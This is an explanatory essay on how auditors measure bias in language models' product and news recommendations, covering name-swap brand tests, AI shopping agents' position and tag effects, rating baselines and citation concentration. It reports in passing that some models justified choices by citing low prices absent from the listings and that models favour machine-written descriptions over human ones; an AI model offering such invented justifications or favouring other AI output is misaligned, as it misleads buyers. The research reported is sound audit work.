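Training text can explain a pattern in a model's answers without justifying it. This is easiest to see when a question has a right answer, because a wrong answer is still wrong even if it comes from the training text. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and varied how famous the wrong answers were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 67% of the time when the wrong answers were more obscure than the right one and 59% when they were more famous.

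The size of the effect is uncertain. One smaller model, Llama 3 8B, did about equally well in both conditions. The figures for Claude also conflict. When the wrong answers were famous, it chose the right answer 59% of the time and supposedly chose one of the two most famous options 51% of the time. The right answer was always the least famous option, so the two percentages should not add up to more than 100%.

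The best argument for the training-frequency baseline is that it separates the imbalance already in the training text from the imbalance the developer added. Suppose experts rate the two invented items equally, so each should get 50%, but the model gives the well-known one 94%, a surplus of 44 points. Matching the text would have given it 80%, so the text accounts for 30 of those points, and training or sampling added the other 14. The maker of the lesser-known item can complain about all 44 points, but can only accuse the developer of adding 14 of them.

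With an open model, an auditor can trace the added part by testing, at temperature 1, the version that existed before preference training. If that version names the well-known item 80% of the time and the finished model names it 94% of the time at the same temperature, the increase came from later training. This doesn't prove that the developer meant to promote the item, since raters who like familiar answers could have caused the same increase.

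Developers also partly control the inherited part, because they decide which websites to include, which copies to remove and which sources to repeat. If a developer doubled the weight of a shopping site that mostly covers the well-known item, an auditor who counted the weighted text would call the effect inherited, while one who counted the original web pages would call it added.

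## Real and invented brands: the same product under a different name

A name-swap test needs neither sales figures nor the training text. Its null hypothesis is that a product listing will rank the same whichever name it carries, if the rest of its content is unchanged.

To change the brand, the auditor replaces the brand name, product name, trademarks, codes and web address on the product page with placeholders, then fills in one set of names at a time. The competing listings stay the same. Because models tend to favour certain positions in a list, the auditor also shows the listings in many orders. The effect of the name is the average difference in rank, or in the rate of being chosen, between requests that are otherwise identical.

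Researchers have long used this design to study hiring. Monaco and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan varied the names on CVs. Such experiments have found that employers favour names associated with white people. However, equal treatment is easier to defend as a standard for CVs than for products, because an applicant's name gives an employer no information about that person's past work, whereas a brand name identifies a company with a record.

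### One real brand among nine invented ones

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou tested which skincare products language models recommend from a list of ten. Each list contained one real product, such as a CeraVe moisturiser, and nine with invented names, such as HydraSync Therapy. All ten had the same active ingredients and price, a rating of 4.5 stars and 5,000 reviews. The researchers dropped any invented name with more than 100 Google results or that led a model to recall a specific product. They then asked GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one product to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin.

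The real brand won all 670 valid trials. If the name made no difference, it would have won about 10% of them. The real brand also won every valid trial when the researchers repeated the test with Anker charging cables and Duracell batteries. The listings weren't identical, because each product had its own short, neutral description, but that is unlikely to explain a perfect score across three models and six kinds of product.

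A small advantage was enough to overturn the preference for real brands. When the models chose between one real and one invented brand with equal ratings, the invented brand won 6% of trials. When its rating was 0.1 stars higher, it won 64%. Chu and Hou drew a straight line between these two results and estimated that the invented brand would win half the trials with an advantage of 0.075 stars. They used the same method to estimate that a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews would have the same effect.

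The models behind these averages differed widely. With the extra 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Its win rate with Claude levelled off at 42.5% even with larger rating advantages, so the experiment found none that would give the invented brand half the wins with that model.

Marketing claims could also lead models to choose an invented brand over the real one. The researchers kept all specifications equal but falsely stated in the invented brand's description that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial had confirmed its effect. The invented brand then won 73% of trials, the same share it would have won with a rating 0.17 stars higher. More extravagant claims, including a research partnership with Stanford, raised its win rate from 69% to 93% with GPT-4o mini but cut it from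 55% to 9% with Claude. When all nine invented brands in a list of ten made the more moderate claims, the real brand won 94% of trials, presumably because the claims no longer set any product apart.

### Familiar names and famous names

The real brands in this experiment were all leading ones, so the results don't show whether the models reward fame or penalise names they don't know. Chu and Hou argue against a general penalty for unknown names because they would expect a product to need a large quality advantage to overcome it. But a small penalty would produce the same results. Separating the two explanations requires also testing the names of real but less popular brands.

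The second study by Monaco and colleagues includes such names. The researchers took 24 questions from their Italian audit and collected five real product pages for each. They changed the names only on the page that ranked closest to the middle in a trial run. A page for a Nox padel racket, for example, also appeared under the names of Adidas, Wilson and an invented brand, Zorvane. Each changed page had five sets of names and four versions of the text (the original and three rewrites that kept all the facts). They used ten page orders and ran each one twice. They tested the three engines from the audit and DeepSeek-V3.2, all with web search off, which gave 38,400 rankings.

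| Comparison | Places gained (out of five) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True brand and product name, compared with invented names | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.69 |
| True brand with invented product name, compared with invented names | 0.30 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Less-known real brand, compared with invented brand | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Better-known real brand, compared with less-known one | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.22 |
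| Rewritten text, compared with original text | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.05 |

The average rank was 3.21 under the true names and 3.65 under the invented ones. The difference of 0.44 is equivalent to the page moving up one place in 44 of every 100 rankings and staying in the same place in the rest. The page ranked better under its true names with all four models.

Less-known real brands ranked significantly higher than invented ones. Better-known brands ranked almost no higher than less-known ones, although they typically had far more Google searches. Whether the models knew a brand at all therefore seems to matter more than how popular it is. Fame could still have a modest effect, since the interval for the difference between better-known and less-known brands reaches 0.22 places.

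Two checks support this reading. In 15 of the questions, both real brands sold a suitable product, so the researchers could use the products' real names instead of invented ones. The better-known brand then ranked 0.27 places above the invented brand, and the less-known brand ranked 0.29 places above it. The researchers also asked the models to guess the brand from pages with the names removed. The models identified it in 38% of attempts, but the true names did not have a larger effect for the pages they recognised more often.

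The same researchers found that engines mention popular brands more often. The two results may be compatible, because a model answering an open question has to recall the brands first, whereas here the prompt supplied all five. Fame may help a brand get onto the list more than it helps it get chosen. Similarly, Parikh found that the brand a model names first in a category was on that model's list of recommendations 83% of the time but was its final pick only 31% of the time.

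### Why one result is so much stronger

A real brand won every trial in one experiment but gained less than half a place in the other, probably mainly because the first used nearly identical products and the second used real pages. Suppose a model gives each listing a score and adds 0.1 points for a familiar name. If ten listings would otherwise all score 7, the familiar one gets 7.1 and wins every time, but if five pages score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, adding 0.1 to one of them doesn't change the order. In practice a model's judgements vary between runs, so a small bonus sometimes moves a page up, and the average gain is a fraction of a place. A test with identical listings is therefore good at detecting a preference but exaggerates how often that preference would decide between real products.

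The two studies also used different kinds of brands. For most product types, Chu and Hou used a brand that appeared in every top-five list the models gave in English, and all its rivals were invented. Monaco and colleagues changed the names on a middling page whose four rivals were always real. Nobody has run both designs on the same products and models, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

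The two studies tested different kinds of wording change, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In one, rewriting a page without adding or removing any facts moved it up by 0.02 places. In the other, a few words about dermatologists won 73% of trials, but those claims gave the models new, false information about quality.

### When a name is evidence

Expecting a model to rank products equally when their listings have the same content is the wrong standard if the brand name gives a buyer information that the listing leaves out. A familiar name can indicate that the company honours its warranties, that its products have a good safety record, or simply that it exists. A shopper who found no trace of an invented brand would have good reason to avoid it. A real new company would at least have a working website and a company registration, so tests with invented names may overstate the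 disadvantage new companies face. Monaco and colleagues suggest testing real companies founded after a model's training ended, with web search on.

How much a name should count depends on how much other evidence there is. In an invented example, a product has an average rating of *x* from *n* reviews. The buyer's prior, meaning the rating they would expect before seeing any reviews, is μ, and they give it the weight of *m* reviews. The best estimate of the product's quality is then

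(*n* × *x* + *m* × μ) / (*n* + *m*).

Suppose the listing shows 4.6 stars from 20 reviews and the prior is worth another 20. For an unknown brand with a prior of 3.8, the estimate is (20 × 4.6 + 20 × 3.8) / 40 = 4.2. For a known brand with a prior of 4.4, it is 4.5. The same listing therefore justifies different rankings. With more reviews, the name matters less:

| Reviews for each product | Unknown brand | Known brand | Difference |
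|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.20 | 4.50 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 4.47 | 4.57 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 4.597 | 4.599 | 0.002 |

Even with 5,000 reviews, a model that always picks the product with the highest estimate would pick the known brand every time. The perfect score in *Incumbent Advantage* is therefore compatible with sensible use of the name. The rating advantage that overturned the preference for the known brand is more informative. With 5,000 reviews for each product, a prior worth 20 reviews justifies ignoring a rating advantage of up to 0.0024 stars. The models' average threshold was 0.075 stars, about 30 times as much, which corresponds to a prior worth 625 reviews. That looks excessive if the reviews are genuine, but less so if a buyer suspects that an unknown seller has bought them.

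### Brands in economics

Economists have long argued that brand names signal quality. A company with a well-known name loses future sales if it sells a bad product, so it has more reason to maintain quality than a company that can close and reopen under another name. The signal is most useful for products whose quality buyers can't judge before purchase, which the economist Phillip Nelson called experience goods. Chu and Hou chose skincare because it is an experience good.

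The models relied on names at least as much for cables and batteries as for skincare, although by this logic they should have relied on them less, since cables and batteries are easier to compare. With equal specifications, the invented brand won 4.6% of the direct comparisons in skincare and 0.8% in cables and batteries. The made-up clinical trial is also hard to reconcile with this defence, because a model that discounts unknown companies should also discount their unsupported claims. Of the three models, only Claude discounted the claims more as they grew more extravagant.

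Research on discrimination suggests a more direct test. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes between unequal treatment caused by taste, by correct beliefs and by mistaken beliefs. In one model it describes, more accurate information about performance reduces discrimination based on beliefs but need not reduce discrimination based on taste. In the table above, the difference likewise falls as reviews accumulate. An auditor could therefore run a test that neither brand experiment included, giving both products 20 reviews, then 5,000, and measuring how large a rating advantage overturns the preference each time.

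*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with retailer names. The researchers studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They measured which websites each model preferred, then swapped the website names between listings. Depending on the model, a product's chance of selection was 19 to 65 percentage points higher under a preferred retailer's name than under a less favoured one's. Some models' explanations cited the preferred retailer's supposedly low prices when the listing gave no price. When the researchers added the same price to both listings, the preferred retailer's selection rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points in all five models they tested.

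Beliefs about price therefore explain part of the preference. But Qwen3.5-27B, for example, still chose the preferred retailer about 94% of the time when both prices were visible. The remaining effect could come from beliefs about delivery or returns, which the listings didn't settle, or from a preference that has nothing to do with quality.

### How a reasonable prior can shut out good products

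In the invented example, relying on names also hurts a newcomer. With 20 reviews, even a perfect five-star rating gives the unknown brand an estimate of only 4.4, below the known brand's 4.5. If its true average is 4.9, it needs more than 35 reviews to overtake, and it will struggle to collect them if buyers follow a model that keeps recommending the known brand. Buyers as a group then never learn that the newcomer is better, even though each recommendation may be reasonable for the buyer who receives it.

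The prior may also be wrong. If unknown brands in this category average 4.2 stars rather than 3.8, the estimate for the newcomer should be 4.4, and the known brand's lead should be 0.1 stars instead of 0.3. Such mistakes can persist because the newcomer gets few chances to disprove them. *Overconfidence and Prejudice* (2019) notes that both theory and evidence suggest that stereotypes can become self-fulfilling through the way people respond to them. Among brands, this could happen if new companies stopped investing in quality because few buyers would try their products.

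A model can learn to favour a name in training and keep favouring it when the name no longer indicates the better product. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, which were labelled with invented shop names. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of training pairs, the models chose that shop in 70 to 75% of test pairs where both products were equally good. When the shop had the better product in half the training pairs, the models chose it about half the time.

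Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, gave the small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini sets of five product profiles and told them that the brand names were random and carried no information. This removed any legitimate reason to rely on a name, so equal treatment is the right baseline. Yet the same profile reached the ChatGPT model's top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% under another. For Gemini's model the gap was 18 points. A small model may fail to follow such an instruction, but a company with an unfavoured name would still be at a disadvantage.

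A familiar name could also hurt, because familiarity helps only if what the model has learned about the company is favourable. When Chen and Koudas revealed the names behind anonymous profiles in another test, the American cable company Spectrum lost 33 points with ChatGPT's model, while Google Fiber gained 12. Many of their questions were about fibre internet, so the model was probably using what it had learned about each company.

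### Would later product outcomes justify the preference?

An auditor could check whether a model relies too much on names by looking at how the products it recommends turn out. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of outcome test for lending. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) explains that if a lender doesn't discriminate, borrowers from a group that is less creditworthy on average should still repay at the same rate as other borrowers. If they repay more often, the lender has probably held them to a higher standard. For brands, the outcomes could be returns, complaints or breakdowns within two years. If the unknown brands that a model recommends turn out better than the known ones, the model has probably held them to a higher standard than their quality justifies.

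Comparing average satisfaction rates can mislead, however. Suppose a model recommends any product with at least an 80% chance of satisfying the buyer. Among the known brands it recommends, half have an 82% chance and half have 98%, so 90% of buyers are satisfied. All the unknown brands it recommends have an 82% chance. The model applies the same threshold to both groups, but an auditor who compared the averages of 90% and 82% would conclude that it is too lenient towards unknown brands. The auditor has to compare products that only just met the threshold. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (2023) adapts this comparison to rankings, and *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) uses outcomes to look for bias in LinkedIn's algorithm.

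The test also needs some recommendations of unknown brands. If a model behaves as it did in the 670 trials and never picks one, there are no outcomes to compare. When the model rates two products about equally, a retailer could occasionally show an unknown brand at random, then track returns for both.

Nobody appears to have run such a test on a language model's product recommendations. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) reviews existing evaluations, which use expert rubrics, stated requirements and user feedback. *ShoppingComp* (2025), for instance, measures the share of a user's requirements that the recommended products meet. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracks visits to retail sites after an AI system recommends a brand, but those visits don't show whether the product was any good.

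The closest available evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who compared pairs of items where the better item met one more of the user's requirements than the worse one. They counted only the cases in which a model selected one item and not the other. When the worse item came from a website the model preferred and the better one from a website it tended to avoid, the model selected the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and types of search). When the websites were swapped, it did so 2% of the time. This suggests that names can outweigh a known difference in how well an item fits the request. But the researchers judged fit from titles and short excerpts, so they could not tell whether the preferred websites made up for the worse fit with, say, faster refunds or fewer cancelled bookings.

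## AI shopping agents: product quality as the standard

Name-swap tests show whether a brand name affects a recommendation, but not which product the model should have recommended. The obvious standard is that it should recommend the best product. This standard matters most for AI shopping agents, which choose a product and put it in the basket themselves, so the buyer may never see the alternatives.

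Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied AI shopping agents in a mock online shop called ACES. For each of eight categories, including fitness watches, staplers and toothpaste, they took eight products from Amazon and displayed them in two rows of four. The agent saw a screenshot of the page and had to buy one product for a typical person with no particular requirements.

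The researchers first shuffled the products' positions and left the listings unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of fitness watch trials, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. Random choice would give 12.5%, so under the uniform baseline all three models favour this watch. Claude chose it 3.6 times as often as chance would predict, and the others about twice as often. Some products, such as the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers, never sold.

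### What changes an agent's choice

In a second experiment, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" (an endorsement from the marketplace). A product with a good position or a tag was therefore no better on average than one without.

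They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives every product on the page a score. The score adds up points for the product's row and column, its tags, its price, its rating and its number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. Price and number of reviews enter as logarithms, so a 10% price rise counts the same for a stapler as for a washing machine. The chance that the agent buys product *j* is then

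P(*j*) = e^(score of *j*) / Σ e^(score of *k*),

where the sum runs over all eight products. If all the scores are equal, each product has a 12.5% chance. Adding one point to a single product's score raises its chance to 28%.

The constant covers everything the other terms leave out, including the brand name, the picture and the product's real features. A large constant is not evidence of favouritism, because the product may be good.

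Position effects are easier to judge. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how often each model would buy a product in its best and worst positions if all eight products were identical.

| Model | Best position | Share | Worst position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, second to fourth columns | 4% |
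| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

For identical products, the uniform baseline is the right one, and all three models depart from it. A preference for the top row might be justified if shops usually list suitable products first, since a high position could then be evidence of quality. But that doesn't explain why the models prefer different columns. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash also switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effects persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list.

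A "Sponsored" tag also lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model, while an "Overall Pick" tag raised it to between 20% and 43%. Advertising could still increase sales, because it often buys a better position. Based on the published coefficients, a product that Claude would buy 10% of the time from the bottom row would be bought about 25% of the time from the top row, even with the "Sponsored" tag (ignoring the effect on the product it displaces). Whether the reactions to the tags are reasonable depends on what the tags mean in a real shop. "Overall Pick" gives the agent useful information if the marketplace awards it for few returns, but not if it awards it for high profit margins.

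Newer models have replaced all three, but a later poster by the same team, which includes GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, still reports position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large gain from endorsements (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*). More reasoning may reduce the position effects. In 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position influenced the final choice mainly when the models used less reasoning effort.

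### When there is a correct answer

Allouah and colleagues also ran tests in which all the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. Any reasonable buyer would choose that listing, so an auditor can count errors without sales figures, expert reviews or knowledge of the buyer. An agent that chose at random from eight listings would be wrong 87.5% of the time.

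When one product had an extra 0.1 stars, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 72% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 29% and GPT-4.1 in about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. When one product had a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in 25%. The models made far fewer errors when the differences were larger. The newest models in the test also made almost no errors when the buyer specified a budget, a colour or a brand.

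These error rates can make the harm look larger than it is. An agent that misses a 1% discount in a quarter of its purchases costs its user 0.25% of the price on average. The errors don't amount to favouritism unless they repeatedly benefit the same product or seller. If they favour products in the agent's preferred positions, they benefit the sellers the shop puts there.

Real products usually differ in more than one way. If one watch is cheaper and another has a higher rating, the right choice depends on how much the buyer cares about price and rating. The logit model shows how each agent trades one against the other. If a product's rating rose by 0.1 stars, the seller could raise its price by about a quarter before Gemini became less likely to buy it, by about a third with Claude and by 67% with GPT-4.1. Given a $30 watch with 4.4 stars and an otherwise identical $45 watch with 4.5 stars,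 GPT-4.1 would tend to buy the $45 watch, while Gemini and Claude would tend to buy the $30 one.

None of these choices is an error unless the buyer has stated a preference. Allouah and colleagues accept that shopping has no single right product, and propose publishing a profile of each agent's sensitivities rather than ranking the agents. An auditor can still test whether an agent responds to stated preferences in the right direction. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and relied less on the "Overall Pick" tag, although some position effects remained.

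### Quality gives an order, not shares

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank the products by quality, that wouldn't settle whether the best one should get every recommendation, as in the best-first version of the quality baseline, or just the largest share, as in the proportional version.

For a single purchase, the natural rule is to buy the best product. If the Fitbit Inspire is the best of the eight watches for a typical person, an agent could buy it every time without favouritism, and Claude, which chose it 45% of the time, chose it too rarely. If another watch is better for that person, Claude should not have chosen the Inspire at all.

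Some of the variety in agents' choices in ACES also helped nobody, because it came from where products appeared on the page and not from their quality or the buyer's needs. An agent that buys the Fitbit when it is in the top row and a rival when it isn't will choose a wider range of products, even though the listings themselves are unchanged.

A better argument for variety is that quality is uncertain. Suppose the evidence gives A a 60% chance of being the better of two watches and B a 40% chance. A model that always picks A gives the buyer the better watch 60% of the time. A model that splits its picks 60 to 40, as B's maker might want, does so only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Uncertainty therefore gives a single buyer no reason to want variety. But it does give buyers as a group a reason, because if the model always picks A and A is worse, they will all buy the worse watch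 and, as with new brands that nobody tries, won't find out that B is better.

Buyers also have different needs. If watch A suits 60% of them and watch B suits the other 40%, always picking A satisfies 60%, while picking at random in the same 60/40 proportion satisfies only 52%. A model could satisfy everyone by first asking the right question, or by naming both watches and explaining whom each one suits. Differing needs are therefore a reason to include several products in an answer or to ask the buyer a question, but not to vary the recommendation at random.

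The third argument is about competition. If agents send every buyer to a slightly better product, its rivals may leave the market, and the survivor can then raise its price. Allouah and colleagues raise this concern about products that the agents never choose, but two of their results make it less pressing. The models often favoured different products, so one product would be unlikely to take the whole market unless one model handled most of the shopping. The agents were also about as sensitive to price as human shoppers, and a 1% price rise would reduce the sales of a seller with a small market share by about 1.6 to 2.2%. A neglected seller can therefore win sales by charging less, although agents may overlook a very small price cut. A competition authority could still object to market concentration, but that wouldn't show that any buyer received bad advice.

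### Who decides which product is better?

Shopping agents rely heavily on customer ratings, which are a poor guide to how products perform in tests. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared average user ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, for 1,272 products in 120 categories. According to a CU Boulder press release (2016), the product with the higher user rating did better in the tests only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. Many of the averages also came from too few ratings to be informative.

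This finding makes GPT-4.1's behaviour in ACES look worse. Choosing the higher-rated of two otherwise identical listings is still correct, because weak evidence is better than none. But paying 67% more for an extra 0.1 stars is hard to defend if ratings predict performance so poorly, and a gap that small is probably an even weaker predictor than the 57% figure suggests.

Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, replicated the weak relationship between customer ratings and test scores, but researchers disagree about what it means. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, consider the low correlation unsurprising on statistical grounds. Another commentary, *Imperfect Progress*, argues that reviews often greatly improve people's ability to judge quality, and that few people use Consumer Reports anyway. Customers may also rate things that a laboratory doesn't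 test, such as comfort or how the seller handled a complaint. However, De Langhe and his colleagues found that ratings don't predict resale prices either, although reliable products should keep more of their value. Resale prices also reflect fashion and brand names, so this finding alone doesn't show that ratings are a poor measure of quality.

Expert reviews are the main alternative, but an auditor who uses them needs to know whether the experts agree. University league tables disagree because they measure different things, and product reviewers could disagree for the same reason. None of the studies of shopping agents measures agreement between reviewers, but an auditor could count how often two reviewers rank a pair of products in the same order. If each reviewer ranks 80% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of pairs (64% where both are right and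 4% where both are wrong). An auditor who used either reviewer as the baseline would wrongly fault a perfect model on one pair in five.

The mistakes may not be independent, because many review sites earn money the same way, through a commission that the shop pays when a reader follows an affiliate link and buys the product. At a rate of 4%, a $200 coffee maker earns the site $8 and a $50 one earns it $2. This gives the site a reason to recommend expensive products and products from shops that pay commission, even if it accepts no money from manufacturers. It gives the site no reason to prefer one brand to another at the same price in the same shop. Affiliate income is therefore a bigger problem for a baseline that compares cheap products with expensive ones than for one that compares similar products.

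Using these reviews as the standard also risks circularity, because chat assistants read them too. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited the sources that chatbots display with their shopping advice. Editorial and product-review sites made up 57% of the websites in ChatGPT's answers and 45% in Gemini's, by a rough automatic classification. TechRadar and Tom's Guide appeared most often in ChatGPT's answers. If an auditor takes quality scores from the same sites, a model can do well by repeating those scores, whether or not they are right. Test results published after the model gave its answers would be a fairer check.

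### Human choices as the comparison

Some researchers compare the models with people instead of using quality scores. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two products in a test shop, using 50 pairs with similar prices and ratings. In some trials they added a line under one product's title saying, for example, that it was a best seller, that the review site Wirecutter had made it a top pick, or that the offer would end within an hour. Thirty people recruited online chose between the same pairs, making 50 decisions each.

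People's choices shifted by 4 percentage points with product order, 5 with ratings, 9.4 with price and 9.9 with the inserted lines. The models' choices shifted more, in some cases by 90 points or more. The researchers conclude that the models have strong biases and are more easily swayed than people.

However, an agent that responds more strongly than people do isn't always biased. If two products are otherwise equal and one has a higher rating, a buyer should choose it every time, so the small human response may mean that people overlooked useful information. One of the inserted lines was "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which halves the price per item and so justifies a strong response. The order in which a buyer sees two products gives no information about either of them, so it should have no effect on the choice, but it affects people's choices too. The human figures may also be too low, since participants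 who clicked through 50 pairs without much thought would respond weakly to everything.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, used human choices to test whether models prefer text written by other models. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site and had models write new ones from lists of the products' features. Models then saw both descriptions of a product and recommended one, and did so again with the order reversed. The researchers repeated the test with abstracts of scientific papers and plot summaries of films. The table gives the results for text by GPT-4.

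| Type of text | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version | Models' excess over 50% | Models' excess over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% | 39 points | 53 points |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 28 points | 17 points |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% | 20 points | 12 points |

The last two columns use different baselines. One could argue that a fair model would choose each description half the time, since both descriptions in a pair refer to the same product. Laurito and colleagues instead define bias as how much more often models choose the machine-written version than people do, because GPT-4 may describe things more clearly. For products, the models look biased by either standard. For film summaries written by the older GPT-3.5, the models chose the machine-written version 56% of the time and people chose it 57% of the time, so the bias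 disappears when people are the baseline.

The human evidence is limited, coming from 13 research assistants, with six for each type of text. They could answer that they had no preference. In the study's 2024 preprint, they chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions in 94 of 322 answers, or 29%. Excluding the 42 answers with no preference raises this to about 34%, still far below the models' 66%.

Laurito and colleagues assume that people's preferences set an upper limit on how much writing style reveals about quality. In their preprint, they mention a possible exception, that models may be "superhuman" shoppers who notice signs of quality that people miss. An experiment that describes the same product twice can't rule this out, since careful sellers might also write better descriptions in real markets. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) defend the human standard in *Reply to Yu et al*, arguing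 that "effective" loses its meaning if the writing no longer has to work for people. They agree that larger and more diverse groups of people should repeat the test.

The effect of style may also be smaller on real product pages. In ACES, a model rewrote one seller's description without inventing features, and that product's share of sales rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, though one raised a phone case's share by 24 points. Monaco and colleagues tested 2026 models and found that rewriting pages had almost no effect.

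Human choices in real purchases are the right baseline for predicting how sales will change when people hand their shopping over to agents. Wadi and Ma's comparison with human field data is closer to this baseline than the two laboratory studies are. Their agents looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank did less to reduce a listing's chance of being inspected. Delegation would therefore help sellers at the bottom of the page, though the agents still don't treat all positions equally. However, human choices can't show that a purchase was good. De Langhe and his colleagues found that people trust ratings far more than the test results justify, and an agent that matched human choices perfectly would make the same mistake.

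### When an answer claims to name the best product

A chatbot sometimes sets a standard for its own recommendation by calling a product the "best". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots and asked each one three times on ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above some search results), from the Netherlands and without logging in. Among the answers that recommended a product or brand, ChatGPT called at least one product the "best" in 73%, Gemini in 43% and AI Overviews in 48%. ChatGPT also expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79%, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

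When an answer calls a product the best, there is a good case for holding it to that claim. A buyer who reads that one phone is the best has a reason to stop looking, and the chatbot's developer can't then defend the choice as one of several reasonable options. The claim can also be tested without quality scores, because two different phones can't both be the best overall. ChatGPT's recommendations changed a lot when the same question was repeated. The average overlap between two answers was 0.18, about what two lists of five products would have if they shared one or two. For Gemini it was 0.29. The true overlap is probably higher, since the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

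The audit doesn't show how often ChatGPT contradicted itself. The overlap covers all the recommended products, not only those labelled "best", and the label could apply to a category, so "best for gaming" and "best on a budget" can both be true. But for 27 to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, some of the three answers included a product labelled "best" and others didn't.

The main objection to judging each system only by its own claims is that a developer could escape the standard by making a few words vaguer. If ChatGPT and Gemini both put the same phone first every time and only ChatGPT calls it the best, the makers of other phones may lose just as many sales because of Gemini's answer. ChatGPT may also use "best" loosely to mean "good". The 73% figure measures how often ChatGPT used the label, not how often the label was wrong.

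An answer's claim that a product is the best is therefore more useful as an additional test than as the baseline. An answer that makes this claim should have evidence for it and should not change when the user asks again, but auditors should still check answers that avoid the word "best" against tested quality. Often the user has already set the standard. If someone asks which phone has the best camera, an auditor can compare every system's answer with camera tests, whether the answer calls the phone "the best" or only "a great option".

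## News outlets in AI search answers: audience, credibility and conventional search results

AI search systems find web pages, summarise them and cite some as sources. News outlets compete for these citations much as brands compete for recommendations, but a fair share is harder to define for outlets because they have political leanings and can refuse to let an AI company use their articles.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyses about 65,000 answers from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. Users asked the questions between March and May 2025 on AI Search Arena, where people compare two systems' answers and pick the better one. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of them to news outlets. Yang draws three conclusions about the news citations, each relying on a different baseline: they go mostly to a few outlets, lean liberal and rarely go to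 outlets with low credibility.

### Equal treatment of outlets

Yang measures concentration with the Gini index, so the baseline is an equal number of citations for every outlet. The index was 0.83 for OpenAI's models, 0.77 for Perplexity's and 0.69 for Google's. OpenAI's models gave 22.8% of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2% to the Associated Press.

However, Yang calculated each index over the outlets that the provider's own models had cited, which gives the providers different candidate sets: 707 outlets for OpenAI, 881 for Google and 1,430 for Perplexity. A provider that cites *n* outlets out of a common set of *N* has an index over the whole set of

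1 − (*n*/*N*) × (1 − G),

where G is its original index. With all 1,795 news outlets in the data as the common set, OpenAI's index rises to 0.93, Google's to 0.85 and Perplexity's to 0.82. Perplexity now looks less biased than Google, because citing hundreds of small outlets once or twice no longer counts against it.

Equal treatment is a demanding standard for news outlets because an international agency covers far more subjects than a local paper. Its articles can therefore answer far more questions.

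### What zero means on the political scale

The political scores come from sharing on Twitter. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched over 1.5 million accounts to American voter records and counted who had shared links to each website between 2011 and 2022. If *r* is the fraction of Republican users who shared a site and *d* the fraction of Democratic users, its score is

P = (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*).

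A score of zero means that users of both parties were equally likely to share the site, which doesn't make its articles politically neutral. Yang calls a site left-leaning below −0.33 and right-leaning above 0.33, the scores at which one party's users were about twice as likely as the other's to share it. CNN counts as centre because it scores −0.132, meaning that Democrats were 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to share it.

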